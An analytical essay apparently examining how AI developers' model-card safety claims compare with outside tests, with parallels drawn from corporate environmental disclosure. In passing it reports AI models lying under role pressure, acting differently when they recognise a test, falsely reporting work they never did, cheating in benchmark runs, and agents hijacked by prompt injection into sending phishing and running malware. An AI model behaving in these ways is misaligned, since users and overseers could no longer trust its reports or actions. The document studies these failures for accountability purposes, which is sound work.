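The biggest advantage of xAI's rule was that outsiders could catch the company breaking it without access to the model or expertise in AI. The LessWrong author and the Midas Project each compared two published numbers, and xAI could not reply that they had misunderstood a judgement about "acceptable" risk. MASK is also public, so researchers with access to a Grok model can run it. In principle, this puts the claim at the highest level of checkability.

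xAI also deserves some credit for publishing the scores that broke the rule. It could have left MASK out of the coding model's card, as it did with its tests of political bias, persuasion and sycophancy.

But a rule that is easy to check can still fail to protect anyone. The LessWrong post's strongest objection is to the choice of test. MASK mainly measures whether a model lies when an instruction or role calls for it, which differs from pursuing hidden goals of its own. A model with such goals might answer honestly whenever it suspected a test. xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may change their behaviour if they recognise a test, but still made MASK its only numerical condition for the risk of losing control.

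### How to pass without becoming more honest

A company that writes its own pass mark, runs the test and publishes the result has several ways to make passing easier.

A company that sets its own pass mark can choose one that its product already meets. xAI published the 50% limit alongside a model card showing that Grok 4 scored 43%, and gave no reason for choosing 50%. A limit of 40% would have blocked every model in the table until xAI changed the test.

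The wording of the instructions matters even more. Grok 4 got its 43% with an instruction to be honest. Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning, scored 47% without such an instruction and 21% with one. The rule didn't specify which prompt to use, so a company could move a model's score by 26 percentage points through this choice alone. The documents are also inconsistent about the instructions in the deployed models. In the framework, xAI wrote that it instructs its models not to deceive users. In Grok 4 Fast's card, it wrote in one part that it had applied this measure to the model, and in another that the deployed instructions contained nothing explicit about deception.

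A model can also pass by chance. If we treat the 1,000 questions as independent, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so Grok 4.1 Thinking's underlying rate could be above 50%. A model with a true rate of 51% would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 50%. If a company tested five slightly different versions with that rate, the chance that at least one passed would be about 77%. Nothing in the cards suggests that xAI did this, but the rule wouldn't have prevented it. The rise from 43% to 49% is probably too large to be due to chance, although the two models had different instructions.

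A developer can also leave part of the product untested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no MASK score for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because the test interferes with the instructions each copy receives. That's a legitimate technical problem, but customers could still use the mode, and nobody outside xAI could tell whether it met the deployment rule.

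For the single-agent mode, xAI used "a modified version" of MASK and did not describe the modification. It listed the new model's result, 27%, beside 43% for Grok 4 and called the new model "significantly more honest". xAI had published the same 43% for Grok 4 on the original test, so it may have reused that figure instead of retesting Grok 4 on the modified version. If so, part of the 16-point improvement could come from the change in the test.

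### The other pass mark

The framework's second numerical condition, which received less attention, was that xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The LessWrong post notes that xAI did not specify whether these questions included ones disguised by a jailbreak.

In the tests reported in Grok 4.1's card, the filter that screens incoming requests missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20% when the tester added an attack designed to get past it. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The filter would therefore meet the 1-in-20 standard only for direct requests. The model itself may refuse some of what the filter misses, so these figures don't prove that the whole product failed the standard. The card doesn't mention the standard or give the number readers would need to apply it.

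xAI's refusal results were also less complete than they looked. In Grok 4's card, xAI described a set of thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported that the model answered 0% of them, to the nearest percentage point. In Grok 4.1's card, it disclosed that a settings error had limited its earlier figures to the English requests. With every language included, Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7%. Outsiders had some reason to doubt the original 0%, because the LessWrong author reported that about a week after xAI published Grok 4's card, the model still gave instructions for making a nerve agent in response to a plain request.

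xAI described two different prompt injection results in the same words, so only the numbers show the difference. In Grok 4's card, xAI wrote that it had observed "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation", and 2% of the attacks in that test succeeded. It used the same sentence in the card for Grok Code Fast 1, where 26.9% succeeded.

### MASK-Rectified, and the end of the rule

xAI (2025) kept the MASK rule in a December 2025 framework written to comply with California's transparency law. The next version (xAI, 2026) took effect on June 30, 2026 and mentions neither MASK nor any numerical pass mark. It requires risks to be "acceptable", with a margin of safety, and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence.

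This was eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5. By then SpaceX had acquired the company, which was calling itself SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on the MASK-Rectified test, and describes it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

MASK-Rectified uses questions derived from MASK, but it no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a reasonable change, because a model that pretends to work at a zoo isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But the pressure in MASK often comes from a role, so a grader who interprets "obviously" loosely could excuse most of the answers that the original test was designed to catch.

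The rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but readers can't tell how much of the drop came from changes to the model and how much from changes to the grading. SpaceXAI could have settled this by running an old model on the new test or a new model on the old one, but neither card includes such a result. SpaceXAI also didn't give the number of questions, though the 0.67% can't come from a single run of the original 1,000, since that would mean 6.7 lies.

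Grok 4.5 would have easily met the old limit on the new test, so xAI didn't need to drop the rule for the model to pass that test. Nobody outside xAI knows whether it would have met the limit on the original test. The new framework may lead to better decisions, because a careful judgement can take account of evidence that one benchmark misses. But the old rule let outsiders see for themselves if xAI would break it, and the new framework doesn't.

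### The launch of Grok 4.5 and the two cards

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8. Musk called it "an Opus-class model" (a reference to Anthropic's models) but faster and cheaper, and "maximally truth-seeking" compared with competitors. The card is dated July 14, so customers apparently had the truth-seeking claim for six days before they had it. SpaceXAI revised the card on July 20.

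The card partly supports the claim. In an internal test, Grok 4.5 made unsupported claims in 0.98% of answers, compared with 1.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI published no competitor's score for MASK-Rectified. It reported a 20.4% rate of "epistemic bias", which makes "maximally" a strong word. Epistemic bias means framing facts in favour of one side of a dispute or giving opinions where the model should stay neutral.

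Another internal test, FalseClaimBench, is probably more relevant to people who use Grok for coding. It checks whether the model reports work, such as a fix, that it never did. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. The other 16% were not fully true, which is much less reassuring than 0.67%. A test like this would have been a better way to judge Grok Code Fast 1 than either applying MASK or exempting the model from it.

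SpaceXAI wrote that the card's main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities, and the capability results fill pages 5 to 18 of 28. It also promised to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Anthropic used such fallbacks as a safeguard for Claude Fable 5, so SpaceXAI was advertising the absence of one kind of safeguard.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12 and was revised on August 17, so any claim that the model has no card is wrong. The date alone doesn't establish that customers could read the card on the day they got the model. In the revision, SpaceXAI corrected several results, including the one for MASK, but its list of changes doesn't give the old figures. Listing the changes is still better than making them unannounced. According to the LessWrong post, xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute from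 Grok 4's card a day or two after publishing it, without changing the "last updated" date.

The later card compares the two models directly, which makes the setbacks easy to find. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Complied with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
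| Failed to respond safely to messages about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Made unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Lied on MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |

SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably", which fits the results of most of its refusal tests. The rate of lying nearly tripled from a very low level, which SpaceXAI didn't comment on in the text. Grok 4.6 also made unsupported claims more often than GPT-5.5, whereas Grok 4.5 had made them slightly less often.

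The newer cards omit some of the less flattering measures. Grok 4.6's card has no section on epistemic bias or FalseClaimBench, on which Grok 4.5 scored 20.4% and 84%. Neither Grok 4.5's card nor Grok 4.6's has a section on prompt injection, although a third of such attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20. Neither repeats the audit in Grok 4.20's card, which tested for sabotage and cooperation with misuse. SpaceXAI may have had good reasons to retire these tests, but a reader who sees only the latest card won't know that they existed.

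Grok 4.6's card also says that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the framework's "safety thresholds". Readers can't check this conclusion, because neither the December nor the June framework gives a maximum score for such knowledge. The missing maximum matters because Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the human experts' score reported in Grok 4's card.

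Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs in tests by Gray Swan. By the time of this model, customers were also finding Grok models in other companies' catalogues. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* describes Grok 4.7 as a model that "checks its own work". This is a process claim, and the entry doesn't give the share of errors that the checking catches.

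## Open-weight developers: few claims, but a model anyone can test

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own computers as often as they like. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can test those models only through a service that the company can change or withdraw. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a researcher who doubts a result can repeat the test on it a year later.

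How much an open-weight developer says about safety is a poor guide to how much outsiders can check. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing body CAISI, the company reported no results for the model's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. CAISI downloaded the weights and published measurements of all three about three weeks after the release.

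### Warnings without test results

Most open-weight developers publish a model card on Hugging Face alongside the weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the cards of the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. They searched the text for safety terms, using risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and also looked for licences and acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do with a model.

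| What the documentation included | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| A term about information security | 288 | 57.6% |
| A term about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 256 | 51.2% |
| A term about harmful bias | 183 | 36.6% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

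These shares probably make the cards look better than they are, because a search for terms can't distinguish a test result from a passing mention. When Chae and colleagues looked at the content, they found safety sections often relied on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". The cards typically didn't explain how the developer had tested the model, how the model had failed or what kind of attack made it less safe.

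A disclaimer like that is true of practically every language model. It applies equally to a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and to one that does so every other time, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It isn't a process claim either, since it doesn't imply that the developer tested anything.

Chae and colleagues argue for a new template for safety cards, so they had a reason to look for gaps, and they don't count how many cards rely on disclaimers. But an earlier review of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), also found gaps. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

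Popularity doesn't seem to lead developers to write more. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a model card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. But a card with many terms can still lack useful results. Mamirov and colleagues also scored developers on how completely they documented their models, and xAI was among the leaders at about 80%. Under their scoring, a company earns credit for covering a topic such as deception in detail, however the model performed.

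### DeepSeek-R1: what the company said and what CAISI measured

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Its paper that month described a final round of training meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, which is a process claim. The paper reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but none from a safety test.

A peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, added a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that safety improved greatly when R1 was combined with the company's "risk control system", which screens conversations from outside the model. DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content out of R1 and that further training could remove its protections. This is more candid than most launch posts. It also implies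 that anyone who downloads R1 gets only moderate safety unless they add their own screening system.

CAISI published its evaluation at the end of the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

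NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests, but chance could hardly explain a gap this wide. Even with only 50 requests, the result would be 47 answers against 4. The gap also doesn't contradict DeepSeek's "moderate" rating, because DeepSeek compared R1 with a model from 2024 and CAISI used newer ones.

The hijacking result is harder to interpret because NIST's summary gives only a ratio, without the rates behind it. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack other developers call prompt injection. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

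One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so its results could help show whether the weakness of DeepSeek's models comes from releasing their weights or how DeepSeek trained them, but NIST's summary combines the American models into one figure. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for American models on harmful requests such as phishing and malware, and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's. If the lower range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist ordinary jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did.

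### A tester with a national interest

CAISI isn't a neutral party. It did the evaluation because President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to study Chinese models, and the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks the evaluation of "adversary" systems and work to ensure American dominance of international standards. (It has no connection with CAISS, the Norwegian centre that reviewed Anthropic's system card.)

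Readers therefore have reason to be careful with CAISI's choice of comparisons and with phrases like "far more susceptible", but less reason to doubt its measurements. DeepSeek or any independent laboratory can run the same weights, so CAISI would be taking a considerable risk if it invented a result. But outsiders couldn't repeat all the tests exactly, because some of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

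CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. The 2026 evaluation covered only ability and cost. V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the set CAISI had fixed in advance. DeepSeek's scores may all have been accurate, but a company that chooses its benchmarks after seeing the results can make a model look more advanced than it is.

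CAISI included V4 in some of the safety tests for its July assessment of GLM-5.2, and it judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the requests used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the tester presented the work, though. It never refused in 10 longer tasks to build working exploits for known software flaws, none of which had an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. If Z.ai had written "refuses malicious cyber requests" in a launch post, the statement would have been mostly true, but readers would not have learned that the model didn't refuse the exploit tasks.

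### The model without the product

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and didn't test Z.ai's and DeepSeek's hosted services. It warned that those services could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A hosted product may screen requests before they reach the model and check its answers before the user sees them, as DeepSeek's risk control system does. The 94% figure therefore applies to a company that runs R1-0528 itself without adding protections. Somebody using DeepSeek's app might get a much safer product, or one that refuses different things.

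In CAISI's July safety tests, the American models had their companies' classifiers switched on, while the Chinese models had none. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between renting an American model and running a Chinese one on its own machines, because those are the versions it would get. But it can't show which developer trained its model more carefully, since a classifier may have blocked requests that the American model would have answered.

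Tests of unmodified weights can also make a model look safer than it is. Users can remove a model's tendency to refuse through abliteration or further training, and CAISI did not test any versions altered this way. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. A refusal rate of 99% would protect against a careless or lazy user, but someone prepared to alter the weights could reduce it to almost nothing. The harm that person could do would then depend on the model's capabilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

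### Meta: longer reports for closed models

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in 2025 and published a short model card. Mamirov and colleagues report that the card mainly covers environmental footprint, model compression, safeguards, community governance, critical risks and fine-tuning. They compared the documentation for five leading models and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluation.

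In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark and said the model had undergone extensive safety evaluation (Fortune, 2026). This time Meta did not release the weights, but it began to publish much more. It promised that its new Safety & Preparedness Reports would cover its results, its reasons for releasing a model and "where our evaluations fell short". This is a good standard because it commits Meta to reporting outcomes and explaining how they support its conclusion.

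Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that deploying the model "within Meta AI", the company's own assistant, presents acceptable remaining risk. Meta wrote another report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, when it added a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. That report compares the mode to the "deep think" modes of other models and concludes that it stays within the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark. Google had published no results when it updated its own Deep Think mode in February.

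For the next version, Meta (2026) set out its reasoning in steps. Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta applied safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta then built and tested several layers of safeguards, concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in every area, and so released the model. A critic can challenge any of these steps, but the one about safeguards matters most because the model would have been above the threshold without them.

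### Muse Spark Open

On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a Muse Spark model for the first time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is only a few sentences long and contains no figures.

| Statement in the launch post | Type of claim | How far an outsider can check it |
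|---|---|---|
| The model has "additional safety post-training" | Process | Readers take the training on trust, but can test how the model behaves |
| The results "demonstrate strong safeguards" in the categories measured | Conclusion, worded like an outcome | Outsiders can test refusals on the weights, but "strong" has no stated meaning |
| Meta evaluated the model under its framework for the most severe risks | Process | The post refers readers to the model card |
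| The model met the framework's thresholds for release | Conclusion | Outsiders can test its abilities, but the judgement is Meta's |
| A full evaluation report will be "available soon" | Process, as a promise | Readers can see whether Meta publishes it |

Anyone can download this model from Hugging Face and test it directly. Other groups also offer copies there, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. But testing it takes money or some compromise. The model has 816 billion parameters, which would fill about 1.6 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Meta's suggested desktop setup is a pair of Apple computers with one terabyte of memory between them, so a home tester would have to use a more compact version, which might behave slightly differently. Renting the model from a hosting company is easier, but the tester then has to find out whether the host has compressed it or added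 filters. CAISI dealt with this kind of problem by first reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure its copy of GLM-5.2 was working properly.

A test would also have to push the model hard enough to show what it can do. Outsiders who repeated some of Meta's earlier cyber tests got far higher scores than Meta had.

The most useful test of Muse Spark Open would be on a copy with its refusals removed. Meta's case for releasing version 1.1 depended on layers of safeguards, but any layer outside the model, such as a filter or a monitor, doesn't come with the download. The safety training does, but users can undo it. Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor how people use their models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for attacks and close accounts. In the launch post, Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations,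 but it didn't say whether the model met the thresholds with its safety training intact or after someone had tried to remove it. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, whether the release was safe could depend on which of these Meta tested.

Meta has not released the weights of all its models. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September through its coding tool and its paid service, but held back the strongest reasoning mode until it could "finish additional safety testing" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would release that model's weights. Meta also wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Outsiders can examine these models only under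 conditions Meta sets.

The timing of a safety report matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone three days after its launch, but Meta cannot recall copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded. If the full report reveals a serious weakness, Meta can fix the next version, but people can keep using the old one.

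## What research on environmental reports and hospitals says about such claims

Outsiders can download Muse Spark Open and test it, but for most launches they have little beyond the developer's own statements. It would help them to know whether the kind of claim a company makes predicts how well it performs. There have been too few AI launches to settle this, so the best evidence comes from older fields. Companies have published environmental reports since 1989, and researchers can compare many of them with records of the companies' emissions. Medical researchers have argued for even longer about whether to judge hospitals by what doctors do or by what happens to patients.

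### Hard and soft claims

Early studies of environmental reports contradicted each other. Patten (2002) found that American companies with more toxic emissions relative to their sales disclosed more environmental information, and Cho and Patten (2007) found the same. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that cleaner companies disclosed more. Both results are plausible, since companies may disclose more either to publicize good performance or to repair a bad reputation.

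Clarkson and colleagues studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries, using data for 2003. They scored each company's voluntary reporting on 95 items, of which 79 were "hard", meaning that outsiders could verify them, and 16 were "soft". According to a press release, Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study* (2007), a company makes a soft claim when it states that it has an environmental policy and a hard claim when it compares its performance with the industry average. The researchers measured pollution with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American law requires many companies to report their releases of certain chemicals every year.

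*Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure* (Clarkson, 2012), a set of lecture slides, reports that cleaner companies ranked only slightly higher for disclosure within their industries. Moving from the worst to the best in an industry on toxic emissions was associated with a rise of about 14% of the length of the disclosure ranking. The mix of claims differed much more. Soft items made up 34% of the disclosure score for the 61 good performers, judged by how much of their toxic waste they recycled, and 51% for the 61 poor performers.

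Clarkson concluded that good and poor performers disclosed similar amounts in different forms. That describes the numbers better than the press release's headline, which readers could take to mean that the longest report comes from the cleanest company. The averages also can't be used to judge a single company, because about a third of a typical good performer's score was soft too.

The distinction between hard and soft claims only roughly matches the one between outcome and process claims. Some process claims are hard. For example, an outsider can check a company's claim to have a certified management system by looking at the certificate. OpenAI's claim of 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5 would be soft.

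The scoring of performance data also helps in reading system cards. A company earned one point for giving a figure and more for putting it in context. Clarkson's slides show how 103 companies in the same industries reported their greenhouse gas emissions in 2006.

| What the company reported about its greenhouse gas emissions | Companies out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Any performance figure | 53 |
| A comparison with earlier years | 48 |
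| A comparison with a target | 26 |
| A breakdown, for example by plant or region | 22 |
| Both a total and a figure adjusted for the company's size | 15 |
| A comparison with rivals or the industry | 3 |

Nearly all the companies that gave a figure compared it with their own earlier figures, and almost none compared it with a rival's. OpenAI similarly compared GPT-6 Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. About half of the companies that gave a figure also gave a target, but OpenAI gave none for Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour.

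### Reporting 22 pollutants out of 27

A company can make only hard claims and still mislead people by choosing which ones to make. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured this for 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They bought their data from Trucost, which estimates the environmental damage businesses do.

For each company, they took two shares and subtracted the second from the first:

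1. The share of relevant environmental indicators for which the company published figures.
2. The share of the company's total environmental damage that those indicators account for.

In their example, a railway's activities produce 27 pollutants, and it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. But those 22 cause only 51% of its damage. The score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, and a positive score means the company looks more open than it is.

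Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse had a selective disclosure score nearly half a standard deviation lower. They attribute this to scrutiny, because activists watch the worst polluters and a polluter caught hiding something has more to lose. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and better protection of civil liberties, which supports their explanation. But neither factor on its own clearly affected how selectively companies disclosed.

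The results are less damning of companies than the word "greenwashing" suggests. Marquis and Toffel say that companies without a foreign stock listing disclosed selectively nearly twice as much as those with one, based on average scores of −0.051 and −0.106. Both scores are below zero, so in both groups the share of damage covered by the published indicators was, on average, larger than the share of indicators published. This can easily happen in heavy industry, where a cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions has reported the most important of many indicators.

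The measure has two other weaknesses. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, although the main results hardly changed when Marquis and Toffel excluded companies that published nothing. Trucost also estimated each company's damage by applying typical pollution rates to its revenue in each industry, so a company that was much cleaner than its competitors could look about as damaging as they were.

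Selective wording may follow a different pattern from selective reporting of figures. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) presents a model in which financially stronger companies may respond to higher pollution by using more language that is misleading but not false. Scrutiny may deter companies from leaving out a figure that outsiders can estimate, but a misleading tone is harder to catch.

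A similar score for an AI launch would be useful. Anthropic's post for Claude Fable 5 gave an average for misaligned behaviour but left out three regressions, so readers can't tell what share of the risk those three represent. Calculating that share would require an agreed list of relevant harms and a weight for each, and AI researchers have neither.

### Vague commitments

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called ClimateBERT to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and classify each as specific or non-specific. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of a company's commitments that are non-specific.

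They applied it to 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies for 2010 to 2020. In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues compared companies that had joined three climate initiatives with companies that had not:

| Initiative | What it involves | Difference in the share of vague commitments |
|---|---|---|
| TCFD | The company publicly supports a set of disclosure recommendations | 3.5 percentage points higher |
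| Science Based Targets | The company announces that it will set a target for outsiders to verify | No clear difference |
| Climate Action 100+ | Large investors press the company directly | 6.3 percentage points lower |

Supporting a disclosure framework is a process claim, and companies that did so tended to make slightly vaguer promises, while those pressed by investors who could ask follow-up questions tended to make more specific ones. These associations may not be causal, since companies chose whether to support TCFD and investors chose which companies to press. Still, readers should be cautious when a developer cites a framework as evidence of the developer's own performance.

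From 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions more, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, there was no sign of a link. The abstract of the published study reports higher emissions growth but doesn't mention this difference between the periods. Companies with more negative environmental news wrote vaguer commitments, and those with vaguer commitments had somewhat more negative news the following year.

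Comparing different companies can also suggest a link that further analysis doesn't support. In *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) divided each company's growth in emissions by how often its executives had mentioned climate on the previous year's calls with investors. Companies with a high ratio seemed to borrow a smaller share of their debt from banks, but about four-fifths of that association disappeared when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, and the rest could easily be chance. They also caution that a high ratio doesn't show that anyone lied, since executives may discuss climate because an analyst asked, and emissions can fall because a company sold a factory.

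Software that detects vague language also has limits. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 works and found no dataset of verified cases against which to test such tools. They say it remains hard to tell specific commitments from vague ones, partly because the people who label the examples often disagree. In a small study, Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, asked experts to label ten passages. Two passages had identical scores for tone, commitment, specificity and hedging, but the experts called only one greenwashing. That one obscured the company's risks, while the other admitted that the cement industry emits a lot of carbon dioxide. A program that counted vague words in system cards could penalise a developer for admitting a weakness in general terms.

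### Saying without doing, and doing without effect

In a 2012 review, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two gaps between words and results. The first, between policy and practice, occurs when an organisation announces a policy but doesn't carry it out. The second, between means and ends, occurs when it carries out the policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal. They thought the second gap was becoming more common because organisations face growing pressure to show that they follow the procedures they announce.

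xAI fell into the first gap when it released a model that broke its own limit on dishonesty. Audits, certificates and leaked documents can all reveal this kind of gap, since they show whether the company did what it said.

An audit can confirm that a developer did the work it announced, but not that the work made the model safer. Suppose a developer announces 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and an auditor confirms every hour from the timesheets. The claim is true, but the testers may have spent those hours on attacks that the model already resisted, or the developer may have ignored what they found. The audit could even mislead readers who take it as confirmation that the model is safe.

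Environmental management systems are procedures for bringing environmental issues into a company's daily decisions, and an outside body can certify that a company follows them. American regulators offered companies incentives to adopt these systems because they assumed the systems would improve environmental performance. Coglianese and Nash wrote in 2001 that this assumption needed evidence "rather than untested optimism".

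Only an outcome can close the second gap. For red-teaming, the developer would have to report how often attacks succeeded before and after it acted on the findings, measured with attacks it had not trained the model to resist.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have long argued that readers should assume the worst when a company doesn't report a result. The argument is known as "unraveling" because each company that discloses its result puts pressure on the next to disclose its own.

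Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. They can publish their scores or keep quiet, but they can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers assume each model scored the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Customers then assume the silent three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and everyone can work out that the only silent developer has the worst score.

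In practice, companies withhold many results. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) gives two reasons from earlier research why the argument can fail.

Publishing a result may harm the developer. If the harm is equivalent to losing 15 points, the developers with 90, 70 and 50 still benefit overall, but the one with 30 would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it stays silent. Customers can then infer that a silent developer scored 30 or less, but they can't tell its exact score. AI developers do face such harm, since a detailed result on biological weapons could help an attacker, and a description of a working jailbreak could help many attackers.

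Outsiders may also not know whether the company has the information. A developer with a terrible result can pretend that it never ran the test. xAI could not easily do this for Grok 4, because one of its advisers had said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The excuse is more believable from a small open-weight developer, which may never have tested for them. Announcing a test weakens the excuse, so when a developer says "we tested extensively" but gives no result, readers have some reason to suspect that the result was disappointing.

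### Telling half the story

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. They give the example of Royal Caribbean, which advertised advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. Another example is a voluntary American programme for reporting greenhouse gases. From 1995 to 2003, electric utilities in the programme reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside it cut theirs. The rules allowed a utility to report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions.

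Their model shows when a company benefits from reporting selectively. The company has two activities, each of which succeeds or fails. The manager may or may not know how each turned out, and can withhold results but can't invent them. If the manager reports a success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist may investigate. An activist who finds a hidden failure punishes the company for hiding it, but not for the failure itself.

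Suppose a success is worth $10 million and a failure nothing, the two are equally likely, and the manager has a 50% chance of knowing each result. The manager knows of one success and one failure, and investors expect a company in that position to hide the failure.

- If the manager reports both, investors value the two activities at $10 million.
- If the manager reports only the success, investors can't tell whether the other result is unknown or hidden. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unknown is two-thirds. An unknown result is worth $5 million on average, so they add $3.3 million, for a total of $13.3 million.
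- If the manager reports nothing, investors suspect more failures and value the activities at about $6.7 million.

Hiding the failure gains $3.3 million over full disclosure. If the activist has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to exceed $33 million to make hiding unprofitable. But if investors think there is a 90% chance that the manager knows each result, they become much more suspicious of a missing one. The gain from hiding the failure then falls to about $0.9 million, and a penalty of just over $9 million is enough.

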